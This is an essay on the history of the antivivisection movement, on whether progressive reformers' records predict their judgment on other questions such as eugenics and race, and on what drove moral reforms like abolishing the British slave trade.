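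Henry Salt, a former Eton schoolmaster who helped found the Humanitarian League in 1891, wanted to go further. In *Animals' Rights* (1892), he argued that animals have rights if people do. He opposed hunting and slaughter as well as vivisection. Cobbe ate meat and thought it necessary. Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe and the Philosophy of Anti-Vivisection* reports that another antivivisectionist, Anna Kingsford, was already arguing that eating meat was neither necessary nor healthy.

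In 1903 two Swedish students, Lind-af-Hageby and Schartau, published an account of experiments on a brown terrier at University College London, alleging that the dog had not been properly anaesthetised. Stephen Coleridge, who led Cobbe's old society, repeated the allegation publicly, and the experimenter, William Bayliss, sued him for libel and won £2,000. Antivivisectionists put up a statue of the dog in Battersea in 1906. Medical students rioted over it the next year, and the council had it removed at night in 1910. A second Royal Commission, which sat from 1906 to 1912, concluded that experiments were morally justifiable if the law regulated them properly.

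### Pain, anaesthetics and licences

Cobbe's main moral claim was that animals suffer and that their suffering matters. According to Stone, Cobbe thought the benefits of a painful experiment might justify it only if they were reasonably certain, there was no other way to get them, and the experimenter caused as little suffering as possible. Cobbe doubted that any experiment met all three conditions. She also thought that counting human pain for more than animal pain was a new form of "Race Selfishness".

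The surgeon Sir James Paget replied that animals feel pain less acutely than people. Cobbe answered that physiologists used animals because their bodies worked like human bodies, so the animals probably felt pain in much the same way. This was a good answer to people who relied on that similarity whenever they applied their results to patients, though it doesn't prove that a rabbit suffers as much as a person.

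The disagreement at the Commission was over how much animal pain mattered, and it continues today. Hardly anyone there said that it didn't matter at all. Charles Darwin testified that inflicting it unnecessarily "deserves detestation and abhorrence". Huxley told Cobbe that he would sacrifice any number of dogs to save one person.

The case for compulsory anaesthesia and licensing was strong by the end of 1875. Britain's main scientific association had recommended anaesthetics in 1871. But in 1873 a laboratory handbook for beginners, which Klein co-wrote, described painful experiments without telling readers to use anaesthetics. The handbook's editor, John Burdon Sanderson, told the Commission that anaesthesia was "a thing taken for granted", but Klein's evidence showed that it was not.

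Defenders of experiments could evidently hold factual beliefs that suited their position too. Some physiologists also relied on curare, a South American poison that paralyses an animal without making it unconscious. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had cited people who survived curare poisoning and remembered being awake throughout. The writer George Henry Lewes nevertheless told the Commission that curare was probably an anaesthetic, because he did not believe conscious sensation was possible without movement.

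Many scientists resented the law. John Simon, a government medical officer, complained that it would treat physiologists like "publicans and prostitutes". Few people would now defend leaving such work unregulated, and the act remained the basis of British law until 1986. But the act was not strict. From 1883 an association set up to promote medical research quietly reviewed licence applications for the Home Office. In 1885, according to Hansard, the Home Secretary confirmed that Klein himself had received a licence the year before.

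### Callousness and human patients

Cobbe claimed that vivisection made its practitioners callous. She quoted the physiologist Elie de Cyon, who wrote that a true vivisector should approach a difficult operation with "joyful excitement". She also described Paolo Mantegazza, an Italian who studied pain by crushing animals in a machine built for the purpose and said he had done so with much love and patience.

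These examples are horrifying, but Cobbe picked them from the writings of a profession she estimated at 250 or more people in Europe. Other experimenters had scruples. The surgeon Robert McDonnell told the Commission that after one severe operation he let his dogs recover, because they were in so little pain afterwards that killing them would be "a cruel sacrifice of life". Even Klein's testimony could not show that experiments had made him callous, since he may have been callous before he started. Testing whether experiments had this effect would have required comparing experimenters before and after their training, or comparing them with surgeons and butchers. An observer in 1880 could conclude only that some experimenters were callous, which was enough to justify inspecting them.

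Cobbe also feared that experimenters would move on from animals to helpless people. In 1875 she quoted a newspaper writer who asked whether they would next use "the idiots in our asylums", criminals and infants. Doctors did later abuse helpless people in research. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed. Nazi doctors killed prisoners in experiments.

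Cobbe was therefore right that powerless patients were in danger, but animal experiments do not seem to have been the cause. The Nazi government restricted animal experiments in 1933. Under the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, researchers should base experiments on people partly on earlier results from animals, so that patients do not face risks that an animal test could have revealed. In 1880 her warning was a good reason to protect patients but weak evidence about what vivisection would lead to.

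### Cures, germs and vaccines

Cobbe wrote that the results of vivisection were "worse than nil", because they misled doctors. Some doctors also doubted its medical value when Parliament passed the 1876 act. Hamilton notes that medicine had no consensus on the benefits of experiments, and *Francis Sibson (1814–1876)* mentions eminent doctors who considered them irrelevant to treating patients. Opinion had moved by 1889, when The Spectator, which opposed vivisection, conceded in its review of Cobbe's book that almost all scientists thought it necessary and most doctors thought it useful.

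Her claim was too strong even in 1880. William Harvey had used experiments on living animals to show that blood circulates, and published his findings in 1628. Those experiments were a major part of the proof in his book, although he reportedly said that the valves in the veins, which he could have seen in a corpse, first gave him the idea. A fair observer in 1880 could have said that experiments had taught physiologists a great deal and had so far cured few patients, but nobody had good grounds for saying that they would never lead to cures.

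Diphtheria antitoxin settled the matter. The disease killed many children, often by blocking their throats. Researchers found that animals injected with gradually increasing doses of the toxin developed a substance in their blood that neutralised it, and they began making serum from horses to treat patients. *Experiments on Animals* (Paget, 1907) collects the hospital results. Stephen Paget was Sir James's son and a former secretary of the research association that advised the Home Office, so he was a partisan, but the figures came from the hospitals.

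One Paris children's hospital gave the serum to nearly all its diphtheria patients from February to July 1894, and 24.5 percent of those admitted died. In the previous four years about 52 percent had died. At another Paris hospital, which did not use the serum, 60 percent died over roughly the same months.

London's fever hospitals began using antitoxin widely in 1895. Their death rate for diphtheria fell from 29.3 percent in 1894 to 22.9 percent in 1895 and 8.3 percent in 1905. Some of that fall could have come from admitting milder cases. But the figures for patients who arrived at the same stage of the illness are harder to explain that way:

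| Day of illness on admission | Deaths in 1894 (%) | Deaths in 1895 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 22.5 | 11.7 |
| 2nd | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| 3rd | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| 4th | 31.6 | 25.1 |
| 5th or later | 30.8 | 27.1 |

Patients who came early benefited most, as one would expect if the serum neutralised the toxin but could not repair damage already done. If cases had become milder in general, patients who came late should have done better too.

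Animal research was not always so successful. Paget admitted that no antitoxin had yet brought tetanus under control. But in 1921 Frederick Banting and Charles Best, working in Toronto, kept a diabetic dog alive with pancreatic extracts, and in January 1922 doctors gave a purified extract, insulin, to a dying fourteen-year-old, Leonard Thompson, who lived another thirteen years. *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research* describes how the argument that experiments were useless lost strength, though some campaigners kept making it, and how the debate moved toward preventing unnecessary harm.

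Many antivivisectionists also rejected germ theory or vaccination. Cobbe called Louis Pasteur's rabies treatment a "supposed discovery". George Jesse, who led a rival society, told the Commission that "folly, vice, ignorance, dirt, and selfishness create disease". Dirt does contribute to disease, but Jesse also saw disease as the penalty for vice, and argued that torturing animals to escape it was therefore wrong.

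Doubting germ theory was still reasonable in 1880, two years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Rejecting smallpox vaccination, which doctors had used for eighty years, was much less reasonable. The movement's moral claim against vivisection did not require rejecting the vaccine, since Edward Jenner had developed it from the observation that people who caught cowpox seemed to escape smallpox.

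### Whether the errors counted against the moral claim

Antivivisectionists had two arguments for abolition. One was that animal pain counts and experiments bring no benefit, so nothing justifies the pain. The other was that torturing animals is wrong even if it brings benefits. Contemporaries noticed the difference. *The Third Report of the Royal Commission on Vivisection* (1907), an article for medical readers, sorted the movement's witnesses by their main argument and described those who argued about man's rights over animals as extremists.

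The antitoxin figures refuted the argument that animal experiments were useless, but not the argument that torture is wrong even when it is useful. Cobbe made both arguments, but she insisted that no true antivivisectionist would "rest a question essentially moral on the issue of a scientific controversy". If experiments did bring medical benefits, she thought people should give up those benefits.

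She was entitled to that view, but her factual claim hid how much harm abolition would do to patients. The superintendents of London's fever hospitals estimated that the lower death rate amounted to 250 lives saved in 1895 alone. Someone who supported abolition in 1880 because it seemed to do patients no harm had good reason to reconsider fifteen years later.

The antivivisectionists' factual errors were poor evidence that animal pain doesn't matter. They would support that conclusion only if people with mistaken moral views were more likely to make such errors than people with correct ones. Anyone who hated vivisection had a motive to believe it useless, whether or not the hatred was justified. Cobbe more or less explained this motive when she wrote that if her side admitted that experiments were useful, it would have to decide how much pain was acceptable for how much benefit, and would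 be fighting "on our enemy's ground". That was a tactical reason to deny the benefits, and it had no bearing on whether they existed.

The movement's errors showed that it was a bad guide to medicine. They also gave anyone who had accepted its moral claim purely on Cobbe's authority a reason to reconsider it. But a reader could check her argument about similar bodies without trusting her about Pasteur. Similarly, physiologists were right about cures, but this did not show that they could regulate themselves.

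### Replacement, reduction and refinement

*The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), by the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch, proposed what people now call the Three Rs. *Replacement* means using methods that need no conscious animals, *reduction* means using fewer animals to get the same information, and *refinement* means causing less pain and distress to the animals still used. Scientists who disagreed with Cobbe about abolition could accept all three, and many countries have since written them into law.

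Animal experiments remain common. POST, the British Parliament's science office, counts 2.64 million procedures on animals in the UK in 2024, about half of them for basic discovery and 22 percent to satisfy regulators. In November 2025 Keir Starmer's government published its *Replacing animals in science strategy*, a plan to work toward ending the use of animals "in all but exceptional circumstances". According to ScienceBlog's *Britain's bold plan to end animal testing gains unlikely unity*, the plan would end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by 2026 and the use of mice to test the strength of botulinum toxin by 2027. The government also aims to cut the use of dogs and non-human primates in tests of human medicines by at least 35 percent by 2030.

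Some academics call these targets arbitrary and unrealistic, according to Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests 'push too hard', scientists warn*. A statement in Understanding Animal Research's *Government publishes alternatives strategy* (2025) welcomes the investment in new methods but predicts that scientists will need animals "for many years to come".

In September, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), issued a rule confirming that companies may use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test a drug's safety before giving it to people. *Progress! Animal Testing Reduced Thanks to Federal Rule Changes* (Vázquez, 2026), an article on a campaigning website, reports that the old wording had suggested that only animal tests were acceptable, and that the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, is closing its last in-house beagle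 laboratory. Experts cited in RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* say that the FDA's wider plan has already had an effect, but that it will be hard to expand the new methods and get other countries' regulators to accept them.

Supporters of replacement also argue that some animal tests predict human reactions badly. This resembles Cobbe's complaint that vivisection misleads doctors, but it is narrower, and researchers can check it one test at a time. Her condition that there must be no other way to get the benefit has also become more important. No laboratory in 1895 could have made diphtheria antitoxin without animals, but a company can now often use cells grown in a dish to test whether a shampoo irritates the eye.

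## Reformers who were right on one question and wrong on another

Frances Power Cobbe was right about animal pain but wrong about germs. She was also right to campaign for women's suffrage and to help bring about an 1878 law that let wives separate from violent husbands. This record would have been a reason to give extra weight to her later positions only if being right about one contested question makes a person more likely to be right about another.

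Testing whether being right on one question predicts being right on another requires a comparison with people who were wrong on the first. One suffragist who supported eugenics proves little. Suppose only 40 percent of suffragists opposed eugenics. They were still better guides on that question than anti-suffragists if 20 percent of anti-suffragists opposed it, but worse guides if 60 percent did. Nobody took such a poll in 1912, and people held every combination of views. Josiah Wedgwood supported votes for women and fought the Mental Deficiency Bill. G. K. Chesterton opposed both eugenics and women's suffrage. Charles Eliot, a former president of Harvard, opposed women's suffrage and lent his name to the London eugenics congress. Many reformers supported both women's suffrage and eugenics.

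### Murphy, McClung, Gilman and Fisher

In 1916, Emily Murphy became the first woman magistrate in the British Empire, serving in Edmonton, Alberta. A lawyer soon objected that she could not judge his client because a woman was not legally a person. She and four other Alberta women, including the novelist Nellie McClung, later took a similar question to court, and in 1929 the Privy Council in London ruled that women were "persons" who could sit in Canada's Senate. McClung had helped women win the vote in Manitoba, partly by staging a mock parliament in which women debated whether men should have the vote.

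Both women also campaigned for Prohibition and for Alberta's 1928 sterilization law. Murphy wrote that insane people had no right to have children. She had fought a rule that denied her legal standing because she was a woman, yet she supported a law that took a basic protection from another group. McClung was right again in the 1930s, when she argued for admitting Jewish refugees to Canada.

The American writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman argued in *Women and Economics* (1898) that depending on men for a living stunted women's lives. Ten years later, in a sociology journal, she proposed that states conscript Black Americans who could not support themselves into a labour corps, which she insisted was enlistment, not enslavement. In her novel *Herland* (1915), an all-female utopia improves itself partly by asking women with bad traits not to become mothers.

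Irving Fisher, a Yale economist, spent three years recovering from tuberculosis and then campaigned for public health. Yale Alumni Magazine's *God and White Men at Yale* recounts that he first pressed the government to reduce pollution and protect mothers and children. After his conversion to eugenics, he complained that special schools gave tubercular children better air and care than ordinary pupils got. He was the founding president of the American Eugenics Society and lobbied for immigration quotas, although he told fellow eugenicists in 1921 that, race aside, he would have been inclined as an economist to favour unrestricted immigration.

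On alcohol, Marginal Revolution's *Irving Fisher on Prohibition* (2013) quotes Fisher as saying that the only permanent solution was "the utter extermination of the liquor traffic". Econlib (2014) cites the historian Daniel Okrent, who says Fisher decided that one drink cut a person's efficiency by 2 percent and used this to estimate a national loss of more than a billion dollars. That estimate assumes people drank when they were about to work. Clarence Darrow, a famous defence lawyer, and Victor Yarros replied in 1927 with *Prohibition Mania*, which opens with chapters on Fisher's logic, his fairness and his idea of scientific accuracy.

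Some reformers supported Prohibition for eugenic reasons. *We Who Champion the Unborn* (2022) traces this argument to Caleb Saleeby, a Scottish doctor who coined the term "racial poison" for alcohol, lead, syphilis and other things he thought harmed both a person and their descendants. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, the largest women's organisation against alcohol, spread similar warnings in schools, and Saleeby called Prohibition America's "Great Experiment in Eugenics". Anyone who believed that drinking harmed a person's descendants had a reason to support both Prohibition and eugenics. Being wrong about both was therefore closer to one mistake than two, and is weaker evidence of poor general judgment than it seems.

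### Leonard and his critics

Thomas Leonard, a historian of economics, thinks many of the progressives' good and bad causes came from the same beliefs. His *Illiberal Reformers* (2016) argues that progressive economists tried to help workers they considered deserving by shutting out people they considered inferior, including immigrants, Black Americans, disabled people and women. His earlier article *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* identifies four beliefs that drew them to both labour laws and eugenics. They thought that statistical research could find the root causes of social problems, that society came before the individuals in it and could therefore control them, that expert administration would make this control work, and that wise administration needed experts and nothing else. The economist Irving Fisher wrote in 1907 that the world consisted of "the educated and the ignorant",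 and that progress required the first to dominate the second.

In *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era*, Leonard (2005) shows that several progressive economists expected a legal minimum wage to put some people out of work and considered this a benefit. Henry Seager of Columbia University thought a minimum wage would identify workers who could not support themselves even after training, and that the state could then isolate or sterilise them. Critics of the minimum wage, such as Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou, also expected job losses but considered them a harm.

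Eugenic reasoning sometimes led to good policies. The eugenicists Paul Popenoe and Roswell Johnson wanted to ban child labour because they thought poor parents would have fewer children if they could not put them to work. They opposed free school lunches for the same reason. Emily Greene Balch, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, also made a eugenic case against feeding poor schoolchildren. Most people now support both child labour laws and school lunches, so Popenoe and Johnson were right about the first and wrong about the second, though they based both positions on the same bad premise.

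Leonard's critics Weisberger and Steinbaum, in *The Exclusionist Legacy of Progressive Economics*, concede that many progressives held racist views but say that free-market economists and journalists shared them. They add that progressives also acted from indignation at child labour and crippling factory accidents. Richard Ely, a founder of the American Economic Association, warned that dividing up Native American reservations would let white swindlers take the land. *The Intellectual Legacy of Progressive Economics* (2017), a longer review by Steinbaum and Weisberger, says that the progressives' prejudices were common across the intellectual elite, including among their staunchest opponents.

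In *The Progressive Legacy Rolls On*, Magness (2018) replies that they give almost no evidence about those opponents. He also rejects their suggestion that progressives excluded people mainly to strengthen workers' bargaining power, while the progressives' opponents did so to protect a social hierarchy. Ely described most Black Americans as "grownup children", and John Commons, another leading progressive economist, wrote that Black people could have entered American industry only through compulsion. William Graham Sumner, a prominent free-market sociologist, condemned the view that Black people were a different order of human being, saying it caused "tyranny and cruelty".

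Magness is persuasive about the progressives' motives, since their own words show contempt as well as concern for wages. But quoting Sumner alone does not show how common his views were among opponents of reform. Chassonnery-Zaïgouche (2020), in *Race in the History of Economics*, reports that several reviewers faulted Leonard's book for a similar gap, its lack of a comparison group. The book shows that many progressives were wrong about eugenics, but not that being a progressive made someone more likely to be wrong.

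Louis Brandeis, the best-known progressive on the Supreme Court, voted to allow Carrie Buck's sterilisation. So did three of the four justices who most consistently opposed progressive economic laws. The fourth, Pierce Butler, a Catholic, was the only dissenter. Hovenkamp points out in *The Progressives* that anti-progressives also supported sterilisation, and that progressives disagreed about race. The mainly white founders of the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, included the progressives Jane Addams and John Dewey. A person's opinion of labour laws therefore seems to have been a poor guide to whether to trust that person on eugenics.

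A reformer's support for government power may have indicated more about how much harm a mistake would do than about how likely the reformer was to make one. Hovenkamp, in *Progressive Racism*, argues that traditional conservatives were just as racist as progressives, but that their distrust of government left much discrimination in private hands, except in the segregated South. Progressives were more willing to write their prejudices into law. Of two people equally likely to be wrong, the one who wants to give officials more power deserves closer checking.

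### Suffragists and Black voters

Elizabeth Cady Stanton helped organise the Seneca Falls convention. During the Civil War, she and Susan B. Anthony led a campaign that collected almost 400,000 signatures for abolishing slavery. They later opposed the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress approved in 1869. It barred states from denying the vote because of race but still let them deny it because of sex.

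They had a serious objection, and some Black reformers shared it. Sojourner Truth, who had been enslaved in New York, warned in 1867 that if only Black men gained rights, they would become masters over Black women. Robert Purvis, a Black abolitionist and James Forten's son-in-law, said he would rather his son never vote than vote when his daughter could not. But Stanton also complained about "Patrick and Sambo and Hans and Yung Tung" making laws for educated white women. The remark insulted Irish, Black, German and Chinese men, and its reasoning would have kept their wives and daughters from voting too.

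Frederick Douglass, who had spoken for women's suffrage at Seneca Falls, answered Stanton at a meeting in New York in May 1869. He objected to the word "Sambo" and argued that Black men needed the vote more urgently, because mobs were dragging Black people from their homes and hanging them from lamp-posts. Someone asked whether this was also true of Black women. Douglass said it was, but "not because she is a woman, but because she is black".

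The suffragists then split into two organisations. Stanton and Anthony led one, and Lucy Stone and her husband Henry Blackwell led the other, which supported the amendment. A supporter of racial equality would have preferred the second group, but in 1867 Blackwell had told Southern legislatures that the votes of white women would outweigh those of Black men and women and keep white people in control.

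The two groups merged in 1890 and tried to win over the white South with arguments like Blackwell's. Anthony asked Douglass not to attend their 1895 convention in Atlanta because she feared his presence would put off Southern women. When she told the Black journalist Ida B. Wells about this, Wells answered that Anthony might have gained members for suffrage but had also reinforced white women's support for segregation. At the 1903 convention in New Orleans, the national leaders said each state branch could set its own policy on race. Belle Kearney of Mississippi promised the delegates that women's votes would secure "immediate and durable white supremacy".

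In 1917 Carrie Chapman Catt, president of the National American Woman Suffrage Association, wrote that women's suffrage would strengthen white supremacy. She told Southerners who feared Black women's votes that white women outnumbered Black women in most Southern states. She used this argument to reassure people who wanted white supremacy, which suggested that their aim was acceptable, though her defenders say she was only answering an objection with arithmetic. That same year she told readers of the NAACP's magazine that suffrage was every woman's struggle. The argument does not seem to have persuaded many Southern legislators, since only three of the eleven former Confederate states had ratified the Nineteenth Amendment when it took effect in 1920.

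Racism among suffragists was not a reason to oppose women's suffrage. Many Southern opponents also wanted white supremacy and expected women's suffrage to weaken it, so racism did not distinguish the two sides. But a suffragist's opinions on race needed separate support. Frances Willard, president of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, came from an antislavery family and supported votes for women, but in 1890 she repeated the claim that drunken Black men threatened white women and children across the South. Ida B. Wells tested the usual excuse for lynching, that it punished rape, against figures from a white-owned newspaper, the *Chicago Tribune*, so readers could check her count whatever they thought of Willard. She found that mobs had accused only about a third of their victims of rape, and that even those accusations were often false.

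When the organisers of a 1913 suffrage parade in Washington asked Wells to march with a separate Black section at the back, she waited in the crowd and joined the white Illinois delegates as they passed.

### Bentham and Mill

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham may have the best record of anyone in his time. He opposed slavery, argued that animals' suffering counts, and saw no good reason in principle to deny women the vote. Around 1785, when English law punished sex between men with death, he wrote an essay arguing that such sex harmed nobody and gave pleasure to those who chose it. He never published the essay, which first appeared in full in 1978.

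In 1797 and 1798 Jeremy Bentham published a plan for managing the poor. A private company, modelled on the East India Company, would keep half a million people in 250 "industry-houses" designed for constant supervision. The company could seize beggars and others with no visible means of support, hold them until their work had paid for their keep, and put their children to work until they grew up. The government never adopted the plan.

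Bentham did not think his pauper plan was cruel. Many poor people were hungry, and he expected to feed and train them cheaply. But the plan did not require their consent, even though his essay on sex between men had relied on the consent of those involved. A reader who knew both works could have used the essay to criticise the plan.

John Stuart Mill supported votes for women and opposed slavery, but he also defended British rule in India and worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years. *On Liberty* excluded "barbarians" from the freedom it argued for. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill feared that British voters, who knew little about India, would let it become "a human cattle-farm" for their profit. He wanted trained administrators to govern it instead, with Indians advising them but not choosing them. Yet when the forces of a governor of Jamaica killed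 more than 400 Black Jamaicans while putting down a rebellion in 1865, Mill led a campaign to have the governor prosecuted for murder.

Mill cared about what happened to colonised people but gave them little say in it. He had rejected the same arrangement for women, although his father had defended it. He could reply that Indians were not yet ready for self-government, but that was a factual claim, and people who benefited from British rule had a motive to believe it. Mill's readers could have compared his account with that of Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian merchant and scholar living in London, who argued in the 1860s that Britain was draining India's wealth and keeping qualified Indians out of senior posts. Bentham had urged the French to free their colonies in 1793, so the moral theory he shared with Mill did not settle the question.

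### How the right and wrong views were connected

Bentham's industry-houses, Mill's views on governing India and Fisher's eugenics all reflect trust in expert administration. Sidney and Beatrice Webb showed the same trust in wanting to remove the "unemployable" from the labour market, long before they admired Soviet planning. Women's suffrage depends much less on such trust, because it gives people power whether or not experts think they will use it wisely. An observer could therefore have accepted a reformer's case for the vote while distrusting the same reformer's plans for people who had no vote.

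Evangelical religion gave many reformers the hope of saving people from sin and misery. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union wanted a "sober and pure world". Fisher, a minister's son, thought eugenics needed "a certain amount of religious flavor". The same hope had inspired many abolitionists, including some who supported colonization, so it explains the reformers' energy better than it explains which of their causes were right.

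Reformers also depended on their audiences. Catt needed votes from Southern legislators, and the farm women who supported McClung on suffrage also campaigned for sterilization. People often adopt the opinions of those they work with, and opinions adopted this way deserve less weight than those they reach on their own. If ten members of a club support eugenics because the club does, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

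For these reasons, judging each claim by its premises works better than ranking the people who make it. A person's record helps with a new question only if the reason they were right before also applies to it. Murphy's argument against excluding women from public office did not support sterilisation and, taken seriously, counted against it. Ranking people also requires agreement on who has been right. In 1910 readers disagreed about whether Gilman was wise to support suffrage, so only older questions such as slavery could have served as a test.

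Judging claims also has limits, because few people have time to examine every argument, and people examine arguments through the assumptions of their own time. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal wrote in *An American Dilemma* (1944) that there must still be "countless errors" about biology that no living person could detect. According to Leonard, Myrdal and his wife Alva were then promoting wider sterilisation laws in Sweden. They rejected racism but did not see sterilisation as the same kind of error, even though Myrdal knew that mistakes were likely.

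### Traditions that did better than chance

Some traditions nevertheless seem to have been right more often than luck would explain. Admirers of utilitarianism, the view that actions are right if they produce the most well-being, often cite Bentham's record, but they picked him because of that record. If a hundred thinkers answered five moral questions by tossing coins, about nineteen would get at least four right and look unusually wise. This comparison understates how hard it was to be right, since few of Bentham's contemporaries shared his views on any of these questions. But he reached several of those views from the same premise, that suffering matters whoever feels it, so they are not separate successes and are better evidence for the premise than for his judgment in general.

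The Quakers are a better test, because people belonged to the group before anyone knew how these disputes would end. They made up less than 1 percent of Britain's population, but nine of the twelve founders of the 1787 committee against the slave trade were Quakers. Four of the five women who called the Seneca Falls convention came from Quaker backgrounds. Quakers also opened one of the first humane asylums for the mentally ill, at York in 1796. This looks like more than luck, although some of the same habits and family connections contributed to several of these campaigns.

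Quaker practice may help explain the record. Quakers let women preach, and their meetings sought agreement rather than outvote a minority, so objectors had more chance to be heard than in most churches. Someone in 1820 could reasonably listen more carefully to a Quaker proposal than to a stranger's.

But Quakers also helped promote Pennsylvania's system of solitary confinement. They hoped it would lead prisoners to repent, but prisoners had no say in Quaker meetings. At the Eastern State Penitentiary in Philadelphia, which opened in 1829, prisoners lived and worked alone, and guards hooded them when they left their cells so that they would not see or recognise one another. Charles Dickens spoke with several prisoners there in 1842 and concluded that the isolation was worse than physical torture.

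## Argument, honour and social change

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their Quaker meeting a protest against slavery based on the Golden Rule. Parliament did not ban the British slave trade until 1807. The moral argument changed little in those 119 years, so something else must help explain why it succeeded when it did.

Why a reform won matters because people often treat its victory as a sign that it was right. Victory is evidence of that only if right reforms win more often than wrong ones, which they probably would if good arguments decided the outcome. If trade, war or national pride decided it, a mistaken reform could win in the same way, as eugenics did in 28 American states.

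### Why Britain gave up the slave trade

The historian Eric Williams gave an economic answer in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped pay for Britain's industrial growth, but that the sugar colonies declined after American independence. They produced too much sugar, and British manufacturers who wanted free trade no longer saw a reason to protect the planters. On this account, the abolitionists succeeded because powerful interests had turned against the planters.

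In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher rejected the claim that the West Indian economy was in decline. He used trade figures to show that the West Indies had a larger share of British trade just before 1807 than in the early 1770s. Planters were also opening up new land in Trinidad and Guiana. Most historians now agree that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain abolished it. That counts heavily against Williams's explanation of abolition, but it does not show what persuaded Parliament.

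Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) examines why Britons, many of whom already disliked slavery, began to campaign against it only in the 1780s. During the American war, British writers mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and Americans answered that Britain ran the slave trade. After Britain lost, Britons could show that their empire still deserved respect by opposing the trade. This explains the timing better than profits or the Golden Rule. It also suggests that a sincere and correct moral campaign might have started much later if the war had gone differently.

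The philosopher Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, also credits national honour. She thinks many Britons already knew that slavery was wrong, but accepted the trade as part of what made Britain prosperous and free. Abolitionists therefore gave them what she calls "We"-reasons, which members of a group give one another about what the group stands for. Both sides claimed to defend British freedom, which slave traders understood as the freedom to trade and own property, and abolitionists as freedom from arbitrary power. The abolitionists could cite Lord Mansfield's 1772 ruling that a master could not force James Somerset, an enslaved man, out of England. The public took the ruling to mean that slavery was against English law.

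Tam's claim that Parliament also did not act out of political expediency seems too strong. In 1806 abolitionists won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies by presenting it as a measure against Britain's enemies in the war with France. The ban ended a large part of the British trade, and a full ban followed a year later. The same abolitionists used moral arguments in public meetings, and strategic ones in Parliament when they thought those would work better.

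### Duels and bound feet

Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that several moral changes happened when people began to feel that an old practice brought them shame instead of respect. The arguments against duelling were centuries old. Duelling was illegal, churches condemned it, and the better shot could easily be in the wrong. Yet in 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea over Catholic rights. Neither man was hurt, and newspapers ridiculed them. Duelling almost disappeared from Britain over the next few decades. Appiah thinks it lost its appeal partly because tradesmen had taken it up, so it no longer marked a man as a gentleman.

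Chinese critics had likewise condemned footbinding for centuries, and a seventeenth-century ban had failed. In the 1890s reformers such as Kang Youwei argued that the custom made foreigners laugh at China. Families also joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered because a family that stopped alone could ruin its daughter's chances of marriage. In Dingxian, a rural county in northern China, the practice went from almost universal among girls in 1889 to extinct by 1919.

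The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a less flattering explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They interviewed elderly village women and concluded that binding kept young girls sitting at home spinning and weaving, and that it declined when factory cloth made the girls' work less valuable. Appiah's explanation may fit the educated reformers better than the villages.

Honour can also help a bad cause. After the army rejected many volunteers for the Boer War as unfit, British eugenicists appealed to fears of national decline. An appeal to patriotic pride would not have shown an observer in 1905 whether a proposed reform was right or wrong.

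### Anderson on power and resistance

Elizabeth Anderson (2015) agrees that abstract argument was not enough, but she thinks the main obstacle was power. She argues that appeals to the Golden Rule largely failed against biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. A slaveholder could accept the rule but dispute how it applied, saying that it required him to be a kind master, just as it required a judge to be fair to a prisoner but not to release him.

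Even people with good intentions had this bias. Anderson's example, as Tam recounts it, is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who believed slavery violated universal human rights but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters, whose rapes and murders he knew about, could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

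Anderson thinks resistance corrected such errors by forcing powerful people to listen and by giving them information. Escapes and broken tools in the French Caribbean drew officials' attention to masters' abuses, and the officials responded by granting enslaved people Saturday afternoons off and a right to complain. Black soldiers showed they could do things that defenders of slavery said they could not.

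Resistance by enslaved people seems to explain Britain's 1833 act abolishing slavery better than its 1807 ban on the slave trade. Tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled at the end of 1831, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300 people. Within months, a committee of the House of Commons was considering how to end slavery. Tam objects that enslaved people did not take part in the earlier campaign as equals. Black abolitionists in London, such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, were a small minority of the movement. She adds that enslaved people had always rebelled, so rebellion cannot explain a breakthrough between 1787 and 1807. This objection is weaker, because the revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 was far larger than earlier revolts and, unlike them, succeeded.

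Tam also questions one of Anderson's main examples, the slave-ship captain John Newton. Some historians think Newton had changed his mind before the campaign began but only found the courage to say so in 1788. If so, the movement changed his willingness to speak more than his beliefs.

A broader objection is that Anderson generalises from one case. She compares several countries, but they were all dealing with Atlantic slavery and influenced one another. If moral progress required the victims to make their own claims, nobody could have won protection for cattle in 1822 or for infants. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says she takes a broadly contractualist view and is concerned with what people owe one another. Her account may leave out animals, even if it is a good one for people who can make claims.

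Nigel Pleasants, another philosopher, gives more importance to the availability of alternatives in *Moral Argument Is Not Enough* (2010). He argues that people could always see that slavery was terrible for slaves, but could hardly imagine an economy without it. Once wage labour had become normal in Britain and the northern United States, slavery looked like a choice. The history of animal experiments fits this argument, since reformers could more easily demand replacements once laboratories could grow cells in a dish. But people do not always adopt an alternative when one is available. Planters in the American South could see free labour in the North and still fought to keep slavery.

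### What it would take to show that reasoning mattered

Some philosophers still think reasoning was a major cause of moral progress. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, for instance, argue that people notice when they treat similar cases differently and revise one of their judgments. On this view, better information about women or Black people led many to see that excluding them was inconsistent.

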